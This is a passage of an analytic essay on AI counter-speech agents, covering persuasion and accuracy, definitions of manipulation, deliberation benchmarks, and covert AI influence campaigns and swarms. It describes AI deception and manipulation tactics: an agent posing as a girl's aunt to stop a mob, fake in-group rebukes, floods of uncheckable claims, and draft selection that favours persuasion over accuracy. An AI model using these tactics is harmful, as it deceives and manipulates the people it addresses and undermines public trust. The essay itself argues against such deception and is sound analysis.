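A much larger study seems to suggest that being truthful does make an AI less persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. They checked 466,769 of the models' claims and rated 81% as accurate. But the changes that made the AI more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. Instructing models to argue with facts and evidence was the most persuasive approach on average, yet it reduced the share of accurate claims from a March 2025 version of GPT-4o from 78% to 62%.

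By the study's estimate, the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training produced 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. The averages across the study were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. That works out to about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about 0.9 at the study's averages.

In one test, a second model chose from at least twelve drafts the one it predicted would be most persuasive. With open models, this added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Nobody had told the system to lie, but it selected drafts only for how persuasive they were likely to be.

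The inaccurate claims seem to have been a by-product of making many claims. After adjusting for the total number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that a larger number of inaccurate ones made the AI more persuasive. Telling one model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive either (−0.7 points, p = 0.157), but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

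The two studies probably don't conflict. Hackenburg and colleagues studied policies, and there is usually real evidence on both sides of a policy question, so a model can replace a false claim with a true one that is about as useful. Costello and colleagues studied theories that were nearly all false, and strong, true evidence for such theories is scarce. No experiment has compared the two situations, but this difference in available evidence would explain why removing falsehoods weakens only the case for the false side.

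The trade-off may also be weaker in newer models. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, and 95.7% of those claims passed the accuracy check. They caution that they tested one model at one point in time. Accuracy can also depend on the side an AI takes. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports a study by Lin and colleagues in which models made more false statements when they argued for right-wing candidates than for left-wing ones. Deployers should therefore check an agent's accuracy on the positions it will defend.

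### The argument for well-meant deception

Suppose a rumour spreads that two men from a refugee hostel have kidnapped a girl, and people are calling for a crowd to gather outside. The girl is safe with her grandmother, but nobody believes the police. The agent could post, "I'm her aunt. She's home and she's fine." The argument for posting this has four premises:

1. The cause is right: the rumour is false, and someone may die if people believe it.
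2. The lie will persuade people whom honest replies would not.
3. The harm it prevents is far greater than the harm it does.
4. Deceiving people is permissible when it prevents far greater harm.

If all four premises are true, the agent may post the lie. Kant rejected the last one, holding that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is. Most people find that too strict, so examining the other three premises is a better way to test the argument.

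A deployer can be wrong about the side it argues for. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, permission to invent evidence added 1.9 points to the AI's effect on belief when it argued for the truth and 7.3 points when it argued for a falsehood. If moving belief one point in the wrong direction does as much harm as moving it one point in the right direction does good, this permission does more good than harm only when the deployer is right more than 79% of the time, since 7.3 / (7.3 + 1.9) = 0.79. Many deployers would believe they meet this standard. But the theories in the experiments included the claim that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which remains disputed. A deployer that felt free to mislead people about "conspiracy theories" would have misled them about an open question.

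The same figures give little support to the second premise. The true gain may be zero rather than the reported 1.9 points, and people with a true cause can usually find good evidence for it. A lie might work better than evidence on an angry crowd with no time to read, but the experiments did not test that.

Discovery could reverse the benefit of a lie. If the girl's real aunt appears, people will have less reason to believe the next denial, even if it is true. As Evans and colleagues note, people who cannot tell an AI's truths from its falsehoods will end up disbelieving both. An automated agent is also likely to be caught, because it can lie so often. If each lie has a one in 10,000 chance of exposure, 100,000 lies will lead to about ten exposures on average. Each exposure would give real evidence to people who already suspect a secret campaign to control opinion.

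Deception wrongs the person deceived even if nobody discovers it. A man who stays home because of the aunt's message has acted on a reason somebody invented to control him, and he had no chance to judge it. A defender could reply that the man would be grateful not to have joined a lynching. That reply is strong for a man who is about to attack somebody, but much weaker for a man who is wrong about benefit rates, or for the other readers of the thread, who have threatened nobody.

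A person who faced the crowd might be justified in lying, but this does not justify giving software a standing instruction to lie in emergencies. The software would have to recognise emergencies, which are rare. Suppose that 100 of a million posts are real emergencies and the software catches them all, but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It would then tell about 1,100 lies, of which about 1,000 would serve no purpose. An agent that detects a possible emergency should alert a person, who can call the police or ask the real aunt to post.

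### Correcting mistakes

Even a truthful agent will make mistakes, and readers will rarely notice them without help. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, when participants did not learn the right answers, an AI that had always been wrong persuaded them in 48% of cases, compared with 38% for one that had always been right. Participants relied on the AI less only when they learned that it had been wrong. A deployer that finds a false claim in its agent's replies therefore has a duty to tell people if the claim could have affected their conclusions, but not if the error is as minor as a misspelled name.

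Costello and colleagues' debriefing shows that corrections can work. Participants whom the AI had argued towards a theory first read that it might have used false information. They then talked to another AI, which had the full transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim. In the second experiment, belief fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below where it had started. In the fourth, participants whom the AI had argued out of a theory also received a correction, and it did not undo the AI's effect. An agent can therefore admit a false claim and still persuade people, at least when its conclusion is true. However, these participants had to read the correction immediately, and people on a social network may never see one.

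When the agent has said something false, the deployer should first tell the interlocutor, in a reply that gives the correct fact and adds no new argument. This reply should not count towards the limit on unsolicited replies. If the interlocutor has told the agent to stop, the deployer should post the correction in the thread without tagging him. The deployer should correct the thread in any case, because other people have read the mistake. The correction should go up before the false reply is deleted, since deletion stops new readers from seeing the mistake but doesn't correct it for those who already have.

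If the mistake was about someone else, such as a quotation attributed to the wrong politician, the deployer should tell that person as well as correct the thread. The deployer also has to check whether other replies repeated the mistake. The Polish agent drew its facts from 23 articles, and an error in one of them could have appeared in dozens of replies to different people, each of whom would need the correction. The deployer can only find those replies if it has kept a record of which sources the agent used for each one.

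## Manipulation and how to tell it from argument

Manipulation is, roughly, influence that bypasses or misuses a person's judgement instead of engaging it. An agent can manipulate people even when everything it tells them is true. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who tries to keep you off a plane by telling you about real, recent crashes. Philosophers disagree about the exact definition, and several common kinds of counter-speech count as manipulation on some definitions but not others.

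### The main definitions and their problems

One definition of manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would fit this definition if it worked as people imagine, because viewers would buy a drink without thinking about why. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that the definition is too narrow. Guilt trips and peer pressure leave their victims able to deliberate, yet most people call them manipulation. A looser definition counts any influence that works by something other than reasons, but this seems too broad, since it includes dressing up for a job interview and showing smokers graphic pictures of what smoking does. Defenders could reply that emotions are sometimes reasonable, but they would then have to say which appeals to emotion are manipulative, which the definition was meant to settle.

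Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition fits software that tests different wordings on thousands of people without their noticing. But manipulation can also be open, as when a teenager nags for a new phone and hides neither the nagging nor its purpose. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, consider covertness a good sign of manipulation but warn that relying on it can backfire. A deployer that worried only about hidden influence could pester people openly and think it had done nothing wrong.

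In 1996, the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion falls short if it does not fit the situation. This explains how someone can manipulate a listener with true reports of plane crashes, which make the listener more afraid than the risk justifies. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this view of manipulation as trickery the most influential account but argues that it fails.

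One difficulty for the trickery account is whose standards count. Suppose a deployer believes that anyone who shares a false rumour about refugees should feel deeply ashamed, and its agent shames people accordingly. If the deployer's own standards count, the agent manipulates nobody, however excessive the shame. Objective standards are safer, because deployers tend to be sure of their cause. The account also leaves out people who give in to nagging just to end it, since they need not be mistaken about anything.

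Nagging is easier to count as manipulation if manipulation is a kind of pressure. In their 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King placed manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion. In one of their examples, a doctor makes clear that she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient can still refuse, but refusing is awkward. Yet Shakespeare's Iago manipulates Othello mainly by arousing false suspicions, not by pressuring him.

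Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers most cases but does not explain what the two have in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several alternatives. In 2025, Noggle suggested that both work by causing mistakes: people who fall for a trick adopt a faulty belief or feeling, and people who yield to pressure act against their better judgement. Michael Klenk focuses instead on the manipulator, who influences people without caring whether the method shows them reasons. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any strict definition will work and treats manipulation as a matter of degree. Klenk's account is the easiest to apply to software because it counts careless influence as manipulation even when there is no malice.

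### Definitions written for AI

Carroll and colleagues are mainly concerned with manipulation that a system's designers never intended. They discuss four features that a definition might use:

- **Incentive:** influencing people increases the reward that the system gets in training. An agent that earns reward for civil answers, for instance, may have an incentive to flatter.
- **Intent:** the system's behaviour looks like part of a plan to reach an objective, not an accident.
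- **Covertness:** people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** on one proposal, people would have been better off without the system's action.

All four features are hard to apply. A system may never act on an incentive, and researchers have no agreed way to measure intent. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests inferring intent from the aims of the designer, the product or the user, or from foreseeable effects. This is fairly simple for a counter-speech agent, because its deployer runs it to change what people think or post. Covertness has no obvious threshold, because a person may know that a system is an AI but not how its makers trained it. Harm is the most contentious. Whether a man is worse off for giving up his opposition to asylum depends partly on who is right about asylum, so political opponents will disagree about which agents manipulate.

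Carroll and colleagues do not combine the features into a single definition, but they think covertness is probably necessary, because influence that someone knows about is persuasion if the person accepts it and coercion if they do not. Nagging, however, fits neither description well.

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, call an AI's output manipulative if it is likely to change people's beliefs or behaviour by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. Their definition requires neither intent nor covertness. They also distinguish between harm done by the process of persuasion and harm done by its outcome, so an agent that tricks someone into a true belief still harms that person's autonomy.

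They rank six mechanisms of persuasion by the risk of this kind of harm. Deception carries the highest risk, followed by manipulative strategies such as threats, fearmongering and pressure to conform. Human-like presentation, building rapport and altering how choices appear, for example by cherry-picking facts, carry an intermediate risk, and personalisation carries the lowest. A reviewer can look for these mechanisms in a transcript without establishing anyone's intent. But a reply that uses one is not necessarily manipulative, because politeness is on the list as a way of building rapport. Researchers also disagree about what to list. *Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), a survey of computational research on persuasion, describes one scheme that divides 40 techniques into ethical and unethical, and reports that the field has no common framework.

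### Six replies to the same post

The table applies each definition to six possible replies to a man who posts that refugees are parasites. It uses the strict sense of "bypasses reason", and in the column for Carroll and colleagues' four features, a reply counts as manipulation only if it has all four.

| Reply | Bypasses reason | Hidden influence | Trickery | Pressure | Four features | Mechanisms |
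|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An appeal to empathy for refugees | No | No | Only if the feeling is out of proportion | No | No | Only if it exploits guilt |
| A warning that the post may cost him his job | No | No | Only if it exaggerates the risk | Only if it is a veiled threat | No | Only if it exaggerates or threatens |
| A rebuke from an account posing as a member of his own group | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if deceiving him harms him | Yes |
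| Arguments fitted to values inferred from his old posts | No | Yes, if he does not know | Only if the arguments are bad | No | Only if they are covert and harm him | No |
| More facts than anyone can check | No | Possibly | Only if he overrates the case | Only if they wear him down | Possibly | Yes, if he cannot follow them |
| Patient, open, accurate argument | No | No | No | No | No | No |

The rebuke from the false account is the clearest case of manipulation, yet it does not bypass reason. The man sensibly infers that if somebody like him disapproves, others in his group may too, but he is relying on a fake account. If a real member of his group wrote the same words, he would feel the same pressure, but few people would call it manipulation. Groups maintain their norms through ordinary disapproval, so pressure alone is too broad a test for manipulation.

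Whether an appeal to empathy or a warning is manipulative depends on whether it is accurate and proportionate. The agent can fairly tell the man that refugees find such posts hurtful, because this is true and relevant. But if it invented a refugee child who cried herself to sleep over his post, it would be making him feel guilty about something that never happened. Warning him that employers read social media is fair if he posts under his own name, but fearmongering if nobody could trace the account to him.

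The philosopher Massimo Renzo's account may be stricter about warnings. He holds that someone can manipulate people into doing what they have reason to do, but for the wrong reason. On this view, even an accurate warning that a man could lose his job over a hateful post might be suspect, because he would delete the post only to protect his job. But keeping a job is a genuine reason, and he can weigh it for himself.

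The definitions differ most on arguments fitted to a person's values. Suppose the software infers that the man is a devout Christian, and the agent appeals to the Christian duty to welcome strangers. He does not know why he received this argument, so the influence is partly hidden. But El-Sayed and colleagues see little inherent harm in personalisation. They think it reasonable to tell one traveller that the train is fast and another that it pollutes less, though they warn that personalisation can make fearmongering more effective.

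The political theorist Keith Dowding would allow persuaders to use only reasons they accept themselves, which would rule out the religious argument if the deployer were an atheist organisation. This seems too strict, because the deployer may fairly point out what follows from the man's own beliefs as long as it does not pretend to share them. Searching his old posts without his consent would still be wrong, but that would not make the argument manipulative.

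Patient, accurate argument is not manipulative under any of these definitions, but it can still be excessive. If the man has said he does not want to hear any more, an agent that keeps giving him good reasons is ignoring his wishes.

### When there are too many facts to check

A reply with too many facts is the hardest to classify as manipulation or argument, because every fact may be true and relevant. The case is also realistic, since AI lost its lead over skilled human persuaders when it had to write at their length and speed. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI used fewer emphatic words than the humans, and that adjusting for emphasis and hedging did not reduce its lead, so the lead does not seem to come from sounding more certain. Humans who made more checkable claims were also more persuasive, so the advantage of volume is not unique to AI.

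The case for long replies is that people judge better when they have more relevant evidence. A textbook isn't manipulative just because it contains more than a pamphlet. People also hold false beliefs for many different reasons, so an agent that stops after three facts may never reach the one that matters to a particular person. How fast people type has no moral significance, so if a well-prepared debater deserves praise for bringing more evidence, it seems odd to condemn a machine for bringing even more.

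The case against arguments that make many claims is that nobody can check them all. At two minutes per claim, checking the 37 claims that AI made in an average conversation would take 74 minutes, while the conversation itself lasted about 14. Debaters call the tactic of making more points than an opponent can answer a "Gish gallop". Readers who cannot check the points have to reject them all or take them on trust, and some will treat the number of points as a sign that the case is strong.

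An agent could make even a careful reader far too confident without stating anything false, by presenting many facts drawn from a few sources. Suppose each fact is 1.2 times as likely to turn up if a conclusion is true as if it is false. A reader who starts out undecided and treats the facts as independent will be about 90% confident after 12 facts, because the odds are 1.2¹², or 8.9 to 1, and 99.9% confident after 37. But if all 37 come from four independent studies, and further facts from the same study add nothing, the reader should be only 67% confident. To discover this, the reader would have to trace every fact to its source.

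Inaccurate claims persuaded Hackenburg and colleagues' participants about as well as accurate ones, which shows that the participants could not reliably tell true claims from false ones. They therefore depended heavily on the AI to be accurate and to choose its evidence fairly. The result does not prove that they had stopped using their judgement, because even careful people believe falsehoods they have no means of recognising, and everyone takes most facts on trust.

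How much evidence is too much also depends on the reader. El-Sayed and colleagues call sound arguments in a language or jargon the audience cannot understand "manipulation masked as rational persuasion". Similarly, 37 facts about benefit rates might help an economist but overwhelm a tired man reading on a bus. The comparison is inexact because he might understand every fact and still be unable to check any of them.

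Klenk's account suggests that whether a long reply is manipulative depends on how the deployer chose its length. If the agent gives many facts because the man raised many points, the reply is meant to show him reasons. If the deployer tested several lengths and kept the most persuasive one without checking whether readers could follow it, the deployer was careless in Klenk's sense, and the reply is manipulative.

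An agent can avoid the problem by starting with the two or three most relevant facts, saying which ones share a source, and offering the rest on request. This would probably make it less persuasive, since AI lost about 30% of its effect when it had to keep to the coached debaters' length and speed.

### How to test whether facts overwhelm people

Researchers could randomly vary the number and quality of facts in a reply to test whether people weigh the evidence or are swayed by the amount of it. If 37 weak or repetitive facts persuaded people as well as 37 strong ones, the number of facts would explain the persuasion. If strong facts were much more persuasive at every length, people would be responding to the content.

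Researchers could also ask people the next day what had changed their minds. Someone who can name a relevant fact probably took in at least part of the argument. Failing to remember one proves less, because most people who know that smoking causes cancer could not cite a study.

To measure how a reply's length affects whether people check its claims, researchers could place three false claims in a reply with 12 claims and three in a reply with 37, and give participants a search engine. Someone who checks three claims at random has a 62% chance of finding at least one false claim in the shorter reply, but only a 23% chance in the longer one. If fewer than 23% of participants found a false claim in the longer reply, its length might be discouraging them from checking at all. The researchers would need to tell every participant afterwards which claims were false.

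The persistence of a persuasive effect is harder to interpret. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* reports four experiments on elections and a ballot measure, in which roughly a third of the effect lasted more than a month. If a change of opinion fades quickly, the person may never have absorbed the reasons for it. But a lasting change doesn't prove that the person reasoned well, because people can also believe propaganda for years.

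Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed, but successful manipulation may also produce approval. A better version would first tell people how the AI had selected its facts, which facts shared a source and which were wrong, and then ask whether they still held their new opinion. If people who had read 37 facts returned to their old opinion much more often than people who had read 12, the longer reply's effect would have depended on something they did not accept once they understood it.

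### Deliberation as a standard

Researchers can also compare an AI's influence with that of a process that many people consider fair. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls for this. In these polls, a random sample of citizens give their opinions on an issue before and after they read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts. Hewitt and colleagues argue that if conversations with an AI change opinions in similar ways, that is some reason to think its influence is legitimate.

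Researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting and the design of chatbots. They randomly assigned 4,088 US participants to talk with one of six AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters were assigned to discuss one of the topics, and the rest talked about travel. Nobody instructed the models to persuade. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of participants said their views had changed.

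Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the AI conversations. This correlation was significant for both the questions on US policy (p = 0.02) and those on chatbots (p = 0.01). Among people who had talked about travel, neither group of questions showed a significant correlation (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26). The significant p-values are evidence of a correlation, but they do not measure its strength. Hewitt and colleagues add that random error in both sets of results probably makes the correlation look weaker than it is.

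Unlike the polls, the AI conversations did not reduce polarisation. On a 0-to-10 scale, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls (p = 0.02). After the AI conversations, it widened by 0.03 points, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.71). Opinions overall became slightly more spread out, though not significantly more than in the control group (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that AI models may tell people what they want to hear more often than political opponents do, but they did not test this.

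If an AI moves people's opinions in the same direction as the polls, that does not show its methods were legitimate, because it could have misled them. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt acknowledge that a model might give faulty or one-sided arguments for the "right" change. They do not want developers to aim for a perfect correlation with the polls, but they would regard a zero or negative one as a warning sign.

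The polls are also an imperfect standard. Somebody has to choose the briefing materials, and another sample of citizens might have changed their minds differently. Hewitt and colleagues point out that the ideal behind the polls comes from Western liberal democracy, and not everyone shares it. An AI might even do better than a poll by giving people an important fact that the briefing left out, yet get a worse score for it.

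Average shifts also hide who changed their mind. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) uses deliberative polls from 32 countries to measure whether deliberation changes who agrees with whom or moves everyone in parallel. Suppose four people rate a proposal 2, 4, 6 and 8. If their ratings change to 3, 5, 7 and 9, the average rises from 5 to 6 but their order stays the same. If the ratings instead change to 8, 3, 7 and 6, the average still rises to 6, but the strongest opponent has become the strongest supporter. An AI that nudged everyone slightly could therefore produce the same average shift as a discussion in which people thoroughly reconsidered their views.

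DeliberationBench is also hard to apply to counter-speech. The models in the experiment acted as discussion partners, whereas a counter-speech agent argues for one side. Hewitt and colleagues also left out immigration, because the relevant information had changed since the most recent poll, so their results can't be used to judge an agent that argues about refugees. When the dispute is about a fact, such as the benefit rate, the agent's reply should match the official figure, even if a deliberative poll would have led people to believe something else.

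## Scale, and who decides which causes are good

A single patient, accurate and labelled reply to a false post manipulates nobody, but a million of them from the same deployer might do harm that no single reply does. Volunteers never had to worry about this because writing replies by hand is slow. *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech* (Schmidt and Koch, 2026) reports that ten people writing by hand took an average of 2.52 minutes per reply. At that speed, one person would need about 42,000 hours, or more than 20 years of full-time work, to write a million replies. At the Polish trial's prices, an agent could write them for about $48,000.

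### The duty to answer hateful speech

Scale might also create obligations, if people have a duty to answer hateful speech. In *Terror, Hate and the Demands of Counter-Speech*, Howard says that everyone has a duty to argue against speech that encourages criminal violence. He bases this on the ordinary duty to rescue people from danger when doing so is not unreasonably burdensome. In his example, Samantha tries to persuade Lenny that he ought to kill Victoria, and a bystander, Bart, can only try to talk Lenny out of it. Howard thinks Bart must try. In his view, the duty begins long before anyone plans an attack, just as a duty to prevent drownings includes putting up warning signs.

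Because the point is to rescue someone, Bart has no duty to say things that will foreseeably achieve nothing, and he must not say things that will make matters worse. He need not take unreasonable risks, and risks become unreasonable sooner for the people under attack than for others. How much he must do also depends on who else is helping. If 100 children are drowning and 100 swimmers are on the beach, each swimmer should save one child, but if some swimmers refuse, the others have to do more.

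Howard's argument concerns violence, so it does not cover a wrong figure for refugees' benefits or insults that endanger nobody, although such insults can still damage people's standing. Lepoutre, in *Hate Speech in Public Discourse*, accepts that public hate speech attacks its targets' dignity and argues that counter-speech blocks this harm better than a ban would. On this view, a good reply reassures people that others accept them as equals. Cepollaro, Lepoutre and Simpson (2023), in their philosophical survey *Counterspeech*, add that it seems unfair to expect the targets to respond, since they would have to focus more on the abuse and put effort into answering it. One proposal they describe is for the state to respond itself or pay others to do so.

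### Handing the duty to a machine

Howard's duty looks easy to delegate. He rejects the idea that people must speak for symbolic reasons, and a hired lifeguard can save a drowning child as well as a neighbour can. If an agent worked, a rich organisation could hardly claim that another five-cent reply was too expensive, so it might have a duty to answer posts that no volunteer would have to. But the trial of AI-written replies on X found no benefit, so at present nobody has a duty to run an agent like that one. The five-cent figure also doesn't include the harm to people whom the classifier wrongly flags. Howard notes that enough unwanted communication can become harassment.

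Delegating counter-speech to AI spares volunteers some abuse, but people still have to label the training data and approve the drafts. Obermaier and colleagues warn that labeling can seriously affect annotators' well-being. Reviewers read little besides hateful posts, whereas volunteers come across them among ordinary ones. An employer can at least pay reviewers, limit their shifts and offer them support.

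Answering every post may also keep hateful ideas in circulation. In *How to talk back*, Fraser reports Lepoutre's view that rebuttals fail when they make the idea they reject more salient. A million replies that each begin by denying that refugees are parasites would repeat the comparison a million times. Cepollaro and her co-authors point to evidence that the risk of backfiring is often exaggerated, though that evidence comes from experiments on fact-checking. An agent can reduce the risk by stating what is true without repeating the insult.

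Reassuring people is harder to delegate to AI than refuting claims, because a machine cannot commit itself to anyone's side. Obermaier and colleagues suggest that AI should supply logical arguments and patiently point out contradictions, while people express empathy and solidarity. This fits the DebunkBot results, in which evidence accounted for most of the persuasive effect.

### One deployer with many voices

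Anyone with $48,000 could use an agent to send a million replies. That is a trivial sum for a government, but more than most of the people receiving those replies could spend.

Public speech was unequal long before AI. A newspaper owner can reach a million readers every morning, and the Nigerian celebrities reached people who had no comparable way to answer. An agent might even reduce that inequality by speaking up for a group too small or too frightened to speak up for itself.

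But a newspaper's readers know they are hearing from one newspaper, however many copies it prints. A deployer can also reach many people without appearing to be many speakers, if it always uses the same name and posts at most one reply per thread. Its replies would still apply one organisation's idea of what is hateful, and repeat its mistakes, in every thread. An agent that mistakes a dialect word for a slur will do so everywhere, whereas twenty volunteers will misjudge different posts. This is a reason to limit the total number of replies too, at least until people have checked a sample of them from each kind of community the agent enters.

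### A false impression of what people think

Suppose 100 people comment on an article about asylum, and 60 want the country to admit fewer refugees while 40 want it to admit more. An agent then adds 50 comments in favour of admitting more, so 90 of the 150 comments, or 60%, are now on that side. A reader who judges public opinion by the comments will conclude that most people want to admit more refugees, even though nobody has changed their mind.

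Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) explain in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that a crowd's combined judgement can be better than an expert's only if its members judge independently. Fifty comments from one agent therefore add at most one independent judgement.

Russia's supporters have used this effect in occupied Ukraine. *Digital occupation* (2025), a joint report by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) and the company OpenMinds, analyses 3,634 automated accounts that posted pro-Russian comments on Telegram between January 2024 and April 2025. DFRLab counted more than 316,000 comments, about 650 a day, many adapted to local conditions. OpenMinds works with governments including Ukraine's, according to BSS (2025), so it is not a neutral party. But The Moscow Times (2025), using a different monitoring service, found something similar on VKontakte.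 Fake accounts there posed as Ukrainians, and their comments and even debates created an illusion of local support. These findings don't show what readers came to believe.

A defender of agents could reply that comment threads don't fairly represent public opinion anyway. Obermaier and colleagues think bystanders may speak up more readily once they realise hateful comments come from a loud minority. If 70% of the country wanted to admit more refugees, the agent's 50 comments would make the thread more representative. But the agent could correct the same impression by posting the survey result once, and a deployer that would rather post 50 comments should consider whether it has such a survey.

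Readers can discount labelled comments, but the labels can get lost when people pass the content on. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) examines this risk in Mali and Ethiopia. Only 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, and many others hear about online arguments from radio programmes and acquaintances. Someone who hears on the radio that "everyone online" supports a policy cannot see which accounts were bots. Bots can also mislead journalists and election monitors who use social media to gauge public opinion.

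### When volunteers step back

An agent may also discourage people who would otherwise have objected, like the participants in Wang and colleagues' study who left the matter to the bot. If enough people do the same, threads could end up with less human opposition than before the agent was introduced.

By contrast, *Threat and Remedy* (Rieger and Haim, 2026) describes experiments by Wu and colleagues with 809 people, in which AI-written counter-speech could make users more willing to join in. However, people were more willing when nobody disclosed that an AI had written it, so a deployer that labels its replies as AI-written should expect a smaller benefit. The experiments also measured people's intentions rather than their later behavior.

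As with Howard's swimmers, volunteers can justifiably do less when others are doing the work effectively, and exhausted ones deserve a rest. But if the agent's replies achieve nothing, volunteers who rely on them leave the people under attack worse off. A deployer could test whether volunteers are stepping back by running the agent in randomly chosen threads and comparing how many human objections appear there and in other threads.

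### Agents on both sides

Suppose two sides of a dispute post 100 comments each, and one side then adds 900 with an agent. Its share of the comments rises from 50% to 91%, which gives the other side a strong reason to do the same. If it does, each side is back at 50%, but only 200 of the 2,000 comments come from people. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side gains by deploying an agent whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did.

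The most advanced form of this would be what Schroeder, Cha and colleagues call a malicious AI swarm. Its agents keep their identities and memories, coordinate towards shared goals, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. In October 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues saw no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence campaigns at scale. They expect teams of people and AI to come first.

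The campaigns exposed so far have often had little reach. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that the company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. According to Ynet's *OpenAI exposes Russian influence campaign built around Israel-based think tank*, OpenAI thought the campaign's immediate reach was limited and worried more that AI makes such networks far cheaper and faster to build. During Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Fear of falling behind may therefore drive an arms race before anyone has shown that these campaigns work.

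Schroeder, Cha and colleagues doubt that well-meaning swarms could win such a race. Platforms tend to reward outrage and fear, and well-meaning deployers cannot ethically use impersonation or deception. An agent that answers every hostile post also lets its opponents decide how much it posts, and many of its replies will go to other machines, which cannot be persuaded.

They would allow labelled "defensive agents" only where someone has detected and verified a manipulation campaign, with independent oversight and public criteria. Even with these limits, they call such agents perhaps the most dangerous countermeasure, because a government could use them to suppress dissent. A deployer that follows their advice could post the evidence once in each affected thread, rather than try to match its opponents' volume. This would give readers a reason to discount all the fake comments together.

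### Every deployer thinks its cause is good

Anyone who believes they are rescuing somebody can invoke Howard's duty. In 2024, OpenAI and Meta traced a network of fake accounts to STOIC, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv. KQED reports that the accounts posed as Jewish students, African Americans and concerned citizens while praising Israel's military and criticising antisemitism at universities. The operation used AI to write comments and invent biographies. According to NBC Los Angeles, OpenAI also linked the operation to fake activist websites, including one called The Good Samaritan.

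*The New York Times* reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs was paying STOIC $2 million for the campaign, according to Michigan Public (2024), and the minister denied it. The evidence that STOIC ran the accounts is therefore stronger than the evidence about who paid. Some of the posts, such as objections to antisemitism, would count as counter-speech on almost any definition, but the same accounts also defended a war.

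OpenAI defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics that hide the identity or intentions of the people behind them. This definition applies regardless of the cause, so it would also cover a vaccine charity that used fake accounts to pose as a hundred worried mothers. But it does not settle which causes a deployer may argue for if it hides nothing. The table compares three possible rules.

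| Case | Only settled facts | Any lawful cause, under equal rules | No unsolicited machine argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine safety | An agent may deny that vaccines cause autism but not argue for compulsory vaccination | Health charities and anti-vaccine groups may both run agents | Some false claims go unanswered unless a person replies |
| Immigration policy | An agent may correct the benefit rate but not argue about how many people to admit | Both sides may run agents | Refugees depend on people to defend them |
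| A government defending its own war | An agent may say little, because many facts are disputed | The government may run an agent, and so may its critics if the law allows them to speak | The government still has press conferences and broadcasts |

Limiting agents to settled facts would keep them out of disputes about values, but it would also stop them from answering much of the speech that counter-speech is meant to address. "Refugees are parasites," for example, is an insult that no statistic can refute. Somebody would also have to decide which facts are settled. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues consider professional fact-checkers remarkably accurate and consistent, but the fact-checkers who rated posts for the study of Grok often disagreed with each other. Even an agent that used only accurate figures would be taking a side on immigration if it corrected every exaggeration of crime by immigrants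 but never an understatement.

The case for equal rules is that people can accept them without agreeing on which causes are good. Rieger and Haim propose, at a minimum, disclosing AI authorship and treating social groups equally, with more demanding forms of public participation where institutions can manage them. Under these rules, a health charity would have to tolerate a labelled anti-vaccine agent that answers anxious parents. If the rules also required agents to be truthful, the anti-vaccine agent would probably be less persuasive than the charity's, because that requirement mainly weakens the side that is wrong. It would help less with immigration, where much of the disagreement is about values and the richer side could post more. Equal rules therefore also need a limit on posting volume that neither side can pay to raise.

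A government at war is a harder case for equal rules, because it decides which causes are lawful. If it has outlawed criticism of the war, its agent will have no lawful opponent. A citizen who criticises the war and gets an official reply two minutes later also learns that the government is reading his posts. Obermaier and colleagues warn that authoritarian governments could use hate-speech detectors to watch dissidents.

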